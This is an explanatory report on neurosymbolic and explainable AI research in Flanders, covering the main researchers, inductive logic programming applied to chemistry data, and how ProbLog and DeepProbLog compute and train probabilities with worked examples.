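# Explainable and Neurosymbolic AI Research at KU Leuven, Ghent and Antwerp

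## The groups and the basic ideas

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with explicit logical components, which a person can write and inspect. Explainable AI is a neighbouring field that studies how to tell a person why a trained model gave a particular output. Researchers at KU Leuven, Ghent University and the University of Antwerp, in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium, work in both fields. Some also work on formal verification, which means proving that a model has a stated property for every input in some range.

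The usual case for neurosymbolic AI starts from what neural networks lack. When KU Leuven (2024) announced a European research grant for its computer scientist Luc De Raedt, he argued that language models such as ChatGPT have no notion of logic or probability, which makes them unreliable for some tasks. The part of this argument about ability soon weakened. Seventeen months later, *Interview with Luc De Raedt* (Demers, 2025) reports him granting that language models now write programs very well, if not perfectly, and that he had never expected to see this in his lifetime. The remaining argument is about assurance, and the question is whether a system with a logical part lets people understand it, or prove things about it, to a degree that a neural network alone does not.

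### Who works where

Most of the researchers are at KU Leuven, in the computer science department's Declarative Languages and Artificial Intelligence (DTAI) section. In a declarative language, the programmer states what holds and the computer works out the steps. The Flemish research register, researchportal.be, lists 152 current researchers in the section. Luc De Raedt works on combining logic, probability and learning. He directs Leuven.AI, the university's AI institute, and is also a guest professor at Örebro University in Sweden. Giuseppe Marra, in the same section, is first author of a 2024 survey of the field with De Raedt and two others. The survey appears in Örebro University's *Luc De Raedt*.

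Jesse Davis and Hendrik Blockeel work on decision trees, an older kind of model, and on tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many trees. Davis's sports analytics gets more press, but his work on verification is more relevant to this report. He and his doctoral student Laurens Devos developed methods for proving properties of tree ensembles. DTAI Stories' *Laurens Devos* lists scalable and verifiable machine learning as Devos's interest. Blockeel and Devos wrote in 2023 about the place of decision trees in responsible AI.

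Tias Guns and Bart Bogaerts work with constraint solvers, programs that find values satisfying a list of stated conditions, as in a timetable or a logic puzzle. They want a solver to justify its conclusions, either to a person or to a separate checking program. Katrien Verbert comes at explanation from the human side. She and Vero Vanden Abeele lead a group that designs explanations around the people who use them, and imec's *Augment* places it within the Leuven computer science department. (Imec is a Belgian research institute for chips and digital technology, with groups at several universities.)

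Leuven.AI's *Members* lists all seven of these researchers at KU Leuven. The list can be out of date, as it still includes Joost Vennekens among its co-leads, although he has been a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) since February 2025, according to VUB AI Lab's *Joost Vennekens*. Other records also place De Raedt, Davis, Guns, Bogaerts and Verbert at KU Leuven, but the list is the main evidence for Marra and Blockeel.

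Part of the constraint-solving work began in Brussels. Guns held posts at the VUB from October 2016 and joined DTAI in October 2020, according to researchportal.be's *Tias Guns*. Bogaerts took his doctorate at Leuven in 2015, was a professor at the VUB from October 2018 to September 2024, and then returned to Leuven while keeping a guest professorship in Brussels. *Curriculum Vitae and Academic File* (Bogaerts, 2025) lists a talk on step-wise explanations for constraint problems in September 2020, a month before Guns's Leuven post began. The two published the full method with Emilio Gamba in 2021. The work is now based at Leuven, and KU Leuven's *Ignace Bleukx* lists papers from 2026 in which Bleukx and Guns extend it.

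Thomas Demeester, an associate professor at IDLab, a laboratory of Ghent University and imec, is the central figure at Ghent. He and De Raedt were joint last authors of the paper that introduced DeepProbLog, a programming language in which neural networks supply the probabilities of logical facts. Demeester leads a research cluster on language processing with Chris Develder. He writes in *Short bio & research interests* that his recent neurosymbolic work concerns clinical reasoning and clinical data, and that most of his time will now go to AI for drug design. He and Develder also supervise a doctoral student who, according to the student's *About Me* page, develops neurosymbolic methods for extracting information from clinical data. Ghent's neurosymbolic research is thus much smaller in scale than Leuven's, and mostly medical.

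David Martens leads the Applied Data Mining Research Group in Antwerp's business faculty and chairs the Antwerp Center on Responsible AI (ACRAI), which he helped found. He is best known for his work on counterfactual explanations, which identify a small change to an input that would have changed the model's decision. ACRAI's *meet the team* credits him and Foster Provost with pioneering the technique in AI. Sofie Goethals is a professor in the same group. Walter Daelemans directs Antwerp's computational linguistics group, which is part of the CLiPS centre in the arts faculty. *Curriculum Vitae* (Daelemans, 2026) still lists him as a full professor. The University of Antwerp says his responsible AI work involves understanding and explaining the output of large language models. It also lists Luna De Bruyne, who works on responsible emotion detection, and José Oramas, a computer scientist who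 works on explaining models of visual data. On the whole, the Antwerp researchers explain models that contain no logic, unlike De Raedt's circle, which builds logic into its models.

### Networks, gradients, rules and trees

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It takes numbers in, such as the brightness of each dot in an image, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products, applies a simple bend to the result, and repeats this through many layers. For a classification task the last layer produces one score per possible answer, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

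$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of answer $i$. Suppose a network classifies an image of a handwritten digit and gives the only three possible answers, "3", "8" and "5", scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These add up to 1, so a programmer can pass them to any program that takes probabilities as input, including a logic program. The probabilities may be inaccurate, though, and a badly trained network can assign 0.99 to a wrong answer.

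Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples with known answers. The programmer first chooses a loss, a number that is large when the output is bad. A common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability on the right answer. If the digit above really is a 3, the loss is $-\ln 0.67$, or about 0.41. The gradient is the list of slopes that shows how the loss changes when each quantity changes a little. For the three scores it is about −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09, so raising the score for "3" and lowering the other two reduces the loss. One step of size 1 against the gradient moves the scores to about 2.33, 0.76 and −0.09, and the probability of "3" rises from 0.67 to 0.77. In a real network the scores depend on the weights, so the training program uses the chain rule of calculus to carry the slopes back through the layers and changes the weights instead. It repeats this for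 thousands or millions of examples. Nothing in this procedure requires the weights to make sense to a person, which is where the difficulty of interpreting networks begins.

If-then rules work quite differently from neural networks. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) uses a standard example about a burglar alarm. The alarm goes off if there is a burglary or an earthquake, and a person calls if the alarm goes off and they hear it. Rules like these, together with facts, make up a logic program. Given that there is a burglary and that Mary hears the alarm, a computer derives that the alarm goes off and then that Mary calls. Every step of the derivation can be inspected, and changing one rule changes the behaviour in a predictable way. However, nobody knows how to write rules that recognise a handwritten 3 from the brightness of its dots, a task that neural networks do well.

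Decision trees lie somewhere between the two because a program learns them from data, but the result is a set of questions. In a small tree for loan applications, the first question might be whether the applicant's monthly income is at least 2,000 euros. If not, the loan is refused. If so, the next question is whether monthly debt payments exceed 600 euros. If they do, the loan is refused, and otherwise it is granted. The program picks the questions and thresholds by looking for splits that best separate good loans from bad ones in past records. Anyone can follow an applicant's path through the tree. An ensemble is usually more accurate, but its output depends on the sum of numbers from several hundred trees, so there is no one path to follow even though each tree is readable.

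### A readable model, an explanation and a proof

People often use "explainable" for three different things, and the loan example keeps them apart.

The small tree is readable by design, and its explanation cannot disagree with the model because the model is the explanation. The tree stays readable only while it is small. A logic program with ten thousand rules is as symbolic as one with three, but no reader could hold it in mind, so a symbolic model is not necessarily understandable.

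Suppose an ensemble of five hundred trees replaces the small tree and refuses an applicant with an income of 2,300 euros and debt payments of 650. A separate program, run after training, tries changed versions of the application and finds that the ensemble would have granted the loan at payments of 590. This is a counterfactual explanation, and anyone can verify it by running the changed application through the ensemble. But it doesn't show how the ensemble works, and another search might return a different, equally correct answer, such as an income of 2,600. Other after-the-fact methods can't be checked this way, because they build a simplified picture of the model that may not be faithful to it. Research on explainable AI has leaned heavily towards after-the-fact methods, as Atzmueller, Fürnkranz and colleagues note in *Explainable and interpretable machine learning and data mining* (2024).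 In UHasselt's *Explainable AI*, a group at Hasselt University, also in Flanders, contrasts its own inherently interpretable systems with this trend.

A proof about a model answers another kind of question, such as whether the refusal stands for every income within 50 euros of 2,300 if the debts stay the same. For the small tree, two comparisons settle it: all those incomes are above 2,000, and 650 is above 600. For the ensemble, a verification program has to reason about how hundreds of trees can combine, which is the problem that Davis and Devos work on. A successful proof covers every income in the range, including those that nobody has tried. It doesn't give the applicant a reason for the refusal, however, because a provably stable model can still be completely opaque. A readable model can also have bad properties, although they are easy to see.

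The word "proof" has a second use in this literature, which causes much confusion. De Raedt told Demers that symbolic methods are explainable by nature, because the proof of an answer is in a sense its explanation. He meant a derivation like the one that ends with Mary's call, which justifies one answer in one case, whereas a verification proof covers a whole set of inputs. In a neurosymbolic system the derivation also starts from facts that a neural network supplied, so a misread image leads to a valid derivation of a wrong answer. De Raedt acknowledges in the same interview that the logical explanation does not let him look deep inside the network.

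### Two claims and the evidence for them

He also claims there that a designer can impose constraints on a neurosymbolic model and know that the model will obey them. Together, his remarks suggest two testable claims.

The interpretability claim is that a neurosymbolic system lets a person see why it gave an output, in terms the person understands, better than a purely neural model that does the same task about as well. Evidence for the claim would be that the system's intermediate concepts, such as "this digit is a 3", mean what their names suggest when researchers check them against labels the system never received. It would also help if people who see the system's reasoning predict its behaviour or catch its mistakes more often than people who see a neural model with an after-the-fact explanation. The claim is weakened if people gain nothing from seeing the reasoning, or if the named concepts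 have the wrong meaning, which can happen even when every final answer is right. For example, suppose a network must label single digits as odd or even, but its training examples show only whether two digits have the same label. A network that calls every odd digit even and every even digit odd will fit those examples perfectly.

The verifiability claim is that one can prove a stated property of a neurosymbolic system for all inputs in a given set, when proving it for a comparable neural model is infeasible or takes far more computation. Suppose one network classifies each of two digit images and a written rule adds the results. Swapping the images can never change the sum, whatever the weights are, because the same network handles both images and addition does not depend on order. A plain network that takes the two images side by side does not guarantee this. However, an engineer could get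 the same symmetry from a purely neural design by passing both images through the same layers and adding the results, so a proof supports the claim only where the property is hard to get without the symbolic part. It counts against the claim if verifiers can prove the same property of ordinary networks with similar computation, or if the guarantee depends on the network classifying its input correctly, since that is usually the doubtful part.

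Different kinds of study can establish different things about these claims. A mathematical proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, but it doesn't show whether a working system meets them. The swapping argument, for instance, holds even for a network that gets every digit wrong.

A benchmark is a shared set of tasks with known answers. Researchers can use it to compare two systems fairly on accuracy, running time or the amount of training data they need, but only for cases like those in the set, and it cannot rule out rare failures. If a system makes no mistakes on 10,000 randomly drawn cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, with the usual 95 per cent confidence.

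Simulations suit systems that act rather than classify. A researcher can let a simulated agent crash a thousand times, which would be unacceptable on a road, and compare the number of crashes with and without a safety component. How much of the result carries over depends on how closely the simulation resembles the real world, which the experiment does not measure.

Only studies with people can directly test whether a model is interpretable, since interpretability is about what a person can see. The good ones measure performance, for instance whether participants spot a wrong recommendation more often when given the explanation. Asking participants whether they liked the explanation is much easier, but an explanation can raise trust in an untrustworthy model.

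## Applications to scientific data: learning readable rules at Leuven since the 1990s

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns if-then rules from examples, so nobody has to write them by hand. Such rules are easy to inspect. KU Leuven researchers have worked on ILP since the early 1990s. Many of the tests used data from chemistry and biology, where scientists want to learn something from a model as well as get predictions from it. These applications are Leuven's oldest evidence on whether symbolic models are interpretable in practice.

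### Learning a rule one condition at a time

Stephen Muggleton founded the field in 1991, and three years later he and De Raedt wrote a survey that set out its theory. Muggleton and De Raedt (1994), in *Inductive Logic Programming*, give the learner background knowledge $B$, positive examples $E^+$ and negative examples $E^-$. The learner must find a hypothesis $H$, which is a set of rules, such that

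$$B \not\models E^{+}, \qquad B \wedge H \models E^{+}, \qquad B \wedge H \wedge E^{-} \not\models \square$$

Here $\models$ means "entails" and $\square$ stands for a contradiction. The background knowledge must not already explain the positive examples, or there would be nothing to learn. Together with the new rules, it must entail all the positive examples and not contradict the negative ones.

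A small example adapted from the survey shows how a search for such rules can work. The background knowledge says that Henry is a parent of Jane, and that Jane is a parent of John and Alice. The positive examples are that Henry is a grandparent of John and of Alice. The negative examples are four false statements: that John is a grandparent of Henry, Alice of John, Henry of Jane, and Jane of Alice. The program starts with the most general rule, that any X is a grandparent of any Y, and tries adding conditions to narrow it.

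| X is a grandparent of Y if... | Positives covered (of 2) | Negatives covered (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| (no condition) | 2 | 4 |
| X is a parent of Y | 0 | 2 |
| Y has a parent | 2 | 3 |
| X is a parent of some Z | 2 | 2 |
| X is a parent of some Z, and Z is a parent of Y | 2 | 0 |

The condition "X is a parent of Y" covers neither positive example. Adding conditions can never make a rule cover more examples, so the program can drop this one and every longer rule that contains it. The best single condition is that X is a parent of some Z. Adding the condition that Z is a parent of Y removes the last two negative examples and completes the rule, which is the same one a person would write by hand. Other systems start with a very specific rule and make it more general.

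The conditions on $H$ don't guarantee that the rule is right. In the survey's version of the example, the learner is given the rule that a grandfather is the father of a parent, but no definition of a parent. It may infer from the examples that X is a parent of Y if X is Y's mother. This rule explains all the examples but leaves out fathers. A person who reads it will notice the gap at once, which is an advantage over a table of weights. But Muggleton and De Raedt state that the results of induction don't necessarily follow from the data, so a readable rule still needs testing.

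### Examples with their own atoms and bonds

In the family problem, each example is a single fact. A molecule is harder to represent because it consists of atoms and bonds whose number varies from one molecule to the next. An ordinary learner needs a table with fixed columns, and "the charge of the third carbon atom" is not a sensible column.

Leuven researchers responded with a setting called learning from interpretations, in which each example is a separate small database. The learner can load one molecule, test its candidate rules on it and move on to the next, which keeps much of the efficiency of table-based learning. The 1994 survey contains a related, more cautious idea. Suppose Tweety and Oliver are birds, and the data record only that Tweety flies. The usual setting permits the rule that all birds fly, even though the data don't show that Oliver does. The cautious setting treats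 anything missing from the data as false and accepts only rules that hold throughout the data, so it rejects this rule because Oliver is a counterexample.

In 1998 Blockeel and De Raedt used learning from interpretations in TILDE, a program that learns decision trees. Blockeel noted in the summary of his dissertation that decision tree learners were popular but few could handle relational data, meaning data about objects and the links between them. Each branching point in a TILDE tree tests a logical condition, such as "the molecule contains a nitrogen atom A". If the condition holds, the next one can refer to the same atom, for example "A has a bond with an oxygen atom". If it fails, later conditions on that branch cannot mention A, since the molecule has no such atom. A version of TILDE that loads examples one by one handled about 100,000 of them, and its running time grew in proportion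 to their number.

WARMR does the same for a different technique. Supermarkets look for products that customers often buy together, and WARMR looks for combinations of logical conditions that often hold together. Luc Dehaspe developed it at Leuven, first with De Raedt and then with Hannu Toivonen of Helsinki. Dehaspe's dissertation and Blockeel's were finished at about the same time, and Blockeel (1999), in *Two data mining PhD theses, K. U. Leuven, Belgium*, announced them together. As Dehaspe and Toivonen (1999), in *Discovery of frequent Datalog patterns*, explain, the user first decides what to count, for instance molecules. The frequency of a pattern $Q$ is then

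$$\text{freq}(Q) = \frac{\text{number of molecules in which } Q \text{ holds}}{\text{number of molecules}}$$

WARMR begins with the shortest patterns and adds one condition at a time. When a pattern falls below the user's frequency threshold, the program skips all its extensions, because they must fall below it too. It therefore finds every pattern above the threshold that can be written with the conditions the user allowed. A tree learner can miss some of these patterns, because it commits to one condition at each branching point and leaves most alternatives unexplored.

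A second step turns patterns into rules. If 40 per cent of examples fit a pattern and 30 per cent fit the same pattern with one more condition, then the extra condition holds in 75 per cent of the examples that fit the first pattern. Dehaspe and Toivonen call this percentage the rule's confidence.

They first tried WARMR on 46,662 alarms that a mobile telephone network produced in one month. According to the article, network experts found WARMR's patterns more informative and useful than those of earlier methods, but the article includes no measurements of this.

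### What the rules said about molecules

ILP's best-known early results were in chemistry, and most of them came from Britain. In a 1992 drug-design study, the program Golem learned rules for when one drug is more active than another. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) reproduces one of them: drug A is better than drug B if B has no added chemical groups at positions 4 and 5, B's group at position 3 has a flexibility above 6, and A's group at position 3 has a polarisability of 1, a hydrogen-donor value of 0 and less flexibility than B's. A chemist can check and dispute every part of that rule, but to anyone else it is nearly as opaque as a list of weights.

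The most careful comparison with other methods concerned mutagenicity, a compound's capacity to cause mutations in DNA. In *Theories for mutagenicity* (1996), Srinivasan, Muggleton and colleagues in Oxford and London studied 230 compounds, 138 of them active. They conjectured that ILP would do significantly better than simpler methods on data that are naturally structural. Their ILP program, Progol, received the atoms and bonds of each molecule and two general chemical measurements. The other methods received the same two measurements and two yes-or-no attributes that chemists had designed for these compounds. Chemists had previously found that linear regression suited 188 of the compounds but not the other 42, so the study treated the two sets separately. The table gives the share of compounds held out of training that each method classified correctly.

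| Method | 188 compounds | 42 compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Decision tree | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Progol with atoms and bonds | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Progol with atoms, bonds and common chemical groups | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Always guessing the commoner class | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The conjecture did not hold on the larger set, where Progol matched the other methods only after it received definitions of general structures such as rings and nitro groups. On the smaller set, Progol beat regression and the neural network, but its margin over the network was about six molecules, and an ordinary decision tree did as well as Progol. The study does show that a rule learner could match the methods of its day without the attributes that experts had made by hand. The neural network was a 1990s model with four inputs, so the result is weak evidence about current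 networks.

Dehaspe and Toivonen took on the harder problem of finding patterns related to cancer. Their data covered 337 compounds, 182 of them carcinogenic in tests on rodents, with about 18,500 facts on atoms and bonds and about 7,000 facts of background knowledge. They searched two thirds of the compounds for patterns and kept the rest to check the resulting rules. After a test for statistical surprise, 215 rules remained.

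Under one of the rules, a compound is not carcinogenic if a cytogenetic test (a laboratory test for damage to chromosomes) is negative and the molecule contains a sulfide group. The rule has a confidence of 86 per cent, while 46 per cent of all compounds are non-carcinogenic. But only 7 per cent of compounds meet its conditions, or about 16 molecules if that figure refers to the two thirds of the dataset that WARMR searched.

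When WARMR had only atoms and bonds as input, it found no pattern with fewer than seven conditions that was related to cancer. Because the search is exhaustive, this is close to a proof that no such pattern exists, though only for these compounds and this frequency threshold. Dehaspe and Toivonen suspected that the database was too small for a disease with so many separate mechanisms.

Ross King, a domain expert who had also worked on the mutagenicity study, helped to interpret these rules, and the researchers found two of them particularly interesting. One was the sulfide rule, because the chromosome test and the sulfide group seemed to predict less well separately than together. The other combined a negative test on bacteria with an atom of a certain electric charge, which might be related to how the compound crosses cell membranes. This is useful evidence that a specialist could get ideas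 from the output, but King was a collaborator, not an outside assessor, and two rules out of 215 is a modest yield.

The same experiment shows how a symbolic name can mislead. The background knowledge included the "Ashby alerts", chemical structures that toxicologists regard as warning signs, but none of the rules used them. Dehaspe and Toivonen thought that general warning signs might be hard to find, but also that earlier researchers might have misinterpreted the alerts when they encoded them as logic. The predicate called "Ashby alert" would then not mean what Ashby meant, and nobody could tell this from the rules alone.

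Learned rules can be tested more strictly than by an expert's opinion. According to Cropper and Dumančić, Muggleton and colleagues evaluated such rules in 2018 by Donald Michie's criterion that people must perform measurably better after seeing a rule. King and colleagues went further by testing hypotheses in the laboratory. Their Robot Scientist uses ILP to form hypotheses about yeast genes, runs the experiments itself and revises the hypotheses based on the results.

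Toxicity prediction has since moved to larger datasets and other methods. *A Comparison of Nine Machine Learning Mutagenicity Models* (Helma, Schöning and colleagues, 2021) tested random forests, neural networks and three other kinds of learner on 8,290 structures, 36 times as many as in 1996, and found accuracies of 80 to 85 per cent. Laboratories agree with each other on the underlying bacterial test at about the same rate, so better algorithms may improve little on such data. Carcinogenicity is even harder to predict. A neural network described in *New public QSAR model for carcinogenicity* was only 60 to 61 per cent accurate on 738 compounds from outside its own dataset. According to *From QSAR to deep learning*, simple rules based on known warning structures are interpretable but often fail on compounds unlike those in their training data.

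### Rule learners after the 1990s

Cropper and Dumančić's review still includes TILDE among the four systems it describes in detail, although the field has changed since TILDE was developed. Dumančić also worked on DeepProbLog.

TILDE showed that a learner could handle many examples, but the number of possible rules is a separate problem, since it is infinite without restrictions. Even checking whether one pattern occurs in an example can be slow, because the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Many newer systems turn the whole search into a logic problem and pass it to an off-the-shelf solver. The user must still specify in advance which relations and how many variables a rule may contain, and choosing these restrictions well is a major challenge, according to the review. Rule learners need few examples, sometimes only one, partly because a person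 has already supplied much of the relevant knowledge.

In predicate invention, a learner creates a concept it was not given. Suppose the family data contain "father" and "mother" but not "parent". A learner then needs four rules to define a grandparent, one for each combination, such as the father of a mother. If it can invent a relation that holds for both fathers and mothers, it needs only three rules, two to define the relation and one that uses it twice. The earliest methods date from the late 1980s, and in 1994 Muggleton and De Raedt listed predicate invention as an advanced topic. Metagol, another of the four systems in the review, can invent predicates as part of its search. Even a fully symbolic learner can produce concepts that need interpreting, because an invented relation has no meaningful name and a person has to work out from the rules that it means "parent".

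The definitions of the learning task have changed to allow for noise, or errors in the data. The 1994 conditions require the rules to entail every positive example and contradict no negative one, so a single mislabelled molecule can cause a good rule to be rejected. Cropper and Dumančić ask only for rules that cover as many positives and as few negatives as possible. This handles occasional errors, but the learned rules still either apply or don't.

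### From uncertain rules to ProbLog

Plain rules are a poor fit for toxicology, where hardly anything holds without exception. Attaching a confidence to each rule helps, but not when two rules apply at once. Suppose compounds with one property are carcinogenic 80 per cent of the time, compounds with another are carcinogenic 70 per cent of the time, and a new compound has both. If the two properties act independently, the probability is $1 - 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.94$. If they are two signs of the same mechanism, it may be no higher than 0.8. We can't tell which is right from the confidences alone. Dehaspe and Toivonen met this problem when they noticed that the biological tests in their rules appeared broadly independent, so that several positive results together made cancer very likely, but none of their rules expressed this.

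Statistical relational learning grew out of the need to combine logic and probability in one model. In *On the implementation of the probabilistic logic programming language ProbLog*, Kimmig, Demoen and colleagues (2011) report that interest had surged in the preceding years and that many languages were competing. Earlier languages such as PRISM already attached probabilities to logical formulas, but De Raedt et al. note that these languages typically imposed further restrictions to make the computation easier.

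*Patterns and Logic for Reasoning with Networks* (2012) names the Biomine project's network as the inspiration for the ProbLog language. This large network connects genes, proteins, diseases and other biological entities, and gives each link a probability that it really exists. A biologist might want to know whether a certain gene is connected to Alzheimer's disease. An ordinary logic program answers yes if it finds any path between them, however doubtful the links, which is not very informative in a large network. It is more useful to know how probable the connection is. A path of two independent links with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5 exists with probability 0.4, but a real network has many paths that share links, so their probabilities cannot simply be added.

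*ProbLog* (2007), by De Raedt, Kimmig and Toivonen, extended the logic programming language Prolog with probabilities and supplied a solver that computes how likely a query is to succeed. They tested it on finding links in real biological networks. Unlike in WARMR, which Toivonen had also worked on, a person writes the rules and the program reasons with uncertain facts. A biologist can still inspect the most probable path from a gene to a disease, generalise it, and search for other genes with a similar connection.

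The solver takes the probabilities on the links as given, although in Biomine they came partly from separate prediction methods.

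## Definitions and proofs: how DeepProbLog joins neural networks to logic

In DeepProbLog, a neural network supplies probabilities that a ProbLog solver would otherwise take as given. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) describe the system in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* as the smallest extension of ProbLog that can integrate neural networks. The meaning of a program and the method of computing answers stay the same, so any guarantee DeepProbLog gives comes from ProbLog.

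### What a ProbLog program means

A ProbLog program consists of a set of facts $\mathcal{F}$, each with a probability, and a set of ordinary if-then rules $\mathcal{R}$. With numbers added, the burglar alarm example looks like this:

```
0.1::burglary.
0.2::earthquake.
0.5::hears_alarm(mary).
0.4::hears_alarm(john).
alarm :- earthquake.
alarm :- burglary.
calls(X) :- alarm, hears_alarm(X).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", the comma means "and", and `X` stands for any person. Each fact is true or false independently of the others.

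A possible world is one complete way in which things could turn out. To build one, choose which facts are true, call this set $F$, and add everything that the rules derive from it. If $F$ contains only the burglary and Mary hearing the alarm, the world also includes the alarm and Mary's call. The probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of its choices:

$$P(w_F) = \Big(\prod_{f \text{ true}} p_f\Big) \times \Big(\prod_{f \text{ false}} (1 - p_f)\Big)$$

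For this world it is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.024, where the last two factors stand for no earthquake and for John not hearing the alarm. The success probability of a query $q$ is the total probability of the worlds in which $q$ is true:

$$P(q) = \sum_{F \subseteq \mathcal{F} :\, q \in w_F} P(w_F)$$

Manhaeve and colleagues trace this way of giving meaning to a program to work by Sato in 1995. Its advantage is that ordinary logic applies within each world, and the only uncertainty is about which world is real. In any given world, Mary either calls or doesn't, and the rules have no exceptions.

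### Four steps from a program to a probability

Suppose a user asks for the probability that Mary calls. The solver first grounds the program by working backwards from the query, replacing variables with particular people or things, and keeping only the parts that could affect the answer. Here it replaces `X` with Mary and leaves out the fact about John.

Next, the solver rewrites the remaining rules as one formula about the three remaining facts:

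$$\text{Mary calls} \leftrightarrow \text{Mary hears} \wedge (\text{burglary} \vee \text{earthquake})$$

Three facts give eight possible worlds. The table lists their probabilities.

| Burglary | Earthquake | World where Mary hears the alarm | World where she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| no | yes | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| yes | no | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| yes | yes | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Mary calls in three of these worlds, so the answer is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14. As a check, the probability of neither a burglary nor an earthquake is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.72) = 0.14. Adding the probability that Mary calls because of a burglary to the probability that she calls because of an earthquake gives 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, which is too high because it double-counts the world with both.

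Each extra fact doubles the number of worlds, and thirty facts give more than a billion, so listing them soon becomes impractical. In the third step, the solver therefore compiles the formula into a form that it can evaluate without listing worlds. In this form, alternatives joined by "or" must exclude each other, so that their probabilities add, and conditions joined by "and" must not share facts, so that their probabilities multiply. "Burglary or earthquake" doesn't qualify because both can happen, but "earthquake, or no earthquake and a burglary" means the same and does. ProbLog does this rewriting with a data structure called a sentential decision diagram.

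The last step turns the compiled formula into a circuit by replacing each "or" with addition and each "and" with multiplication. For Mary the circuit computes

$$0.5 \times (0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1) = 0.14$$

Compilation takes the most computation, but the circuit doesn't depend on the particular probabilities. If the chance of an earthquake changes, only the last step has to run again.

### Neural predicates and digit addition

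A neural predicate is a logical relation whose probabilities are the outputs of a neural network. ProbLog already has a construct for a choice among several outcomes, such as no earthquake with probability 0.4, a mild one with 0.4 and a severe one with 0.2. DeepProbLog allows a network's softmax outputs to take the place of such numbers. The standard example adds two handwritten digits and needs only two lines:

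```
nn(reader, [Image], D, [0..9]) :: digit(Image,D).
addition(A,B,Sum) :- digit(A,J), digit(B,K), Sum is J+K.
```

The first line declares that the network `reader` takes an image and gives a probability to each digit `D` from 0 to 9. The second defines the sum of two images as the sum of their digits.

Suppose the images show a 0 and a 1, and the query is whether they add up to 1. Only two pairs of digits can do this, 0 and 1 or 1 and 0, so grounding discards all the others. The solver then runs the network on both images. For the first image the network gives 0.8 to "0" and 0.1 to "1", and for the second it gives 0.2 to "0" and 0.6 to "1". The probability of the sum is

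$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50$$

In general, if $p_j$ and $q_k$ are the probabilities that the images show $j$ and $k$, then

$$P(\text{sum} = s) = \sum_{j + k = s} p_j \, q_k$$

Nine pairs of digits add up to 8, from 0 and 8 to 8 and 0. Only the network has to learn, because the addition rule is already given.

### How a wrong sum corrects the network

The training examples are queries with a desired probability, such as "the digits in these two images add up to 1" with probability 1, and the individual digits have no labels. The training program therefore has to compute how the probability of the sum depends on each network output, and it can use the same circuit that computes the probability.

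Each input of the circuit now carries a pair, a probability and its gradient, and the circuit combines pairs by the usual rules of calculus:

$$(a, a') \oplus (b, b') = (a + b,\; a' + b')$$
$$(a, a') \otimes (b, b') = (ab,\; b\,a' + a\,b')$$

In the alarm example, suppose we want to learn the probabilities of the earthquake and the burglary, in that order, and keep Mary's hearing fixed at 0.5. The earthquake enters as (0.2, [1, 0]), its absence as (0.8, [−1, 0]), the burglary as (0.1, [0, 1]) and Mary's hearing as (0.5, [0, 0]). The computation goes as follows:

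| Part of the circuit | Probability | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| no earthquake, and a burglary | 0.08 | [−0.1, 0.8] |
| earthquake, or the line above | 0.28 | [0.9, 0.8] |
| Mary hears, and the line above | 0.14 | [0.45, 0.40] |

The derivatives are 0.45 for the earthquake and 0.40 for the burglary. If the probability of an earthquake rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the probability that Mary calls rises by 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045, to 0.185, the same value as 0.5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.7).

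With a neural predicate, the gradient must also pass through the network. The network's outputs $y_1, y_2, \dots$ depend on each weight $\theta$, so the chain rule multiplies three derivatives: the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to the query's probability $P$, $P$ with respect to each output, and that output with respect to $\theta$.

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\theta} = \frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dP} \left( \frac{\partial P}{\partial y_1} \frac{\partial y_1}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial P}{\partial y_2} \frac{\partial y_2}{\partial \theta} + \dots \right)$$

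The circuit gives the middle factor, and ordinary neural network software computes the last one. Neither side needs to know how the other works.

In the digit example, the derivatives of the sum's probability are 0.6 and 0.2 for the first image being a 0 or a 1, and 0.1 and 0.8 for the second. All four are positive, but training does not raise all four probabilities, because the softmax makes the ten digit probabilities for each image add up to 1. With minus the logarithm of 0.50 as the loss, the slopes of the loss for the first image's scores are −0.16 for "0" and +0.06 for "1". One training step therefore raises the score for "0", which is part of the better explanation of the sum, and lowers the score for "1", so the network can learn to read digits from sums alone.

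The same procedure can learn probabilities in the logic program. Manhaeve and colleagues describe a game with two coins and an urn of red and blue balls, in which a player wins by drawing a red ball or getting at least one head. From wins and losses alone, DeepProbLog learns to recognise heads in the coin images and to estimate the share of red balls.

### What the semantics guarantees

Given the network's outputs, exact inference computes the probability that the rules imply. Training does not change the addition rule in a DeepProbLog program, so the program cannot unlearn addition.

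Many other neurosymbolic methods use logic only during training, as a penalty that raises the loss when the network's outputs break a rule. Manhaeve and colleagues point out that these constraints are soft. The designer sets their weight relative to the data, and nothing ensures that the finished network obeys them. So De Raedt's claim that a designer can know the model will obey its constraints is correct for DeepProbLog but not for these methods.

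The guarantee doesn't cover the network's outputs, however, and training doesn't always make them right. Wrong digits can also satisfy the rules, a problem called a reasoning shortcut. In one task, Manhaeve and colleagues gave the system three images of digits, the third showing the sum of the first two. Without an extra term in the loss, the network soon labelled every image 0, because 0 + 0 = 0.

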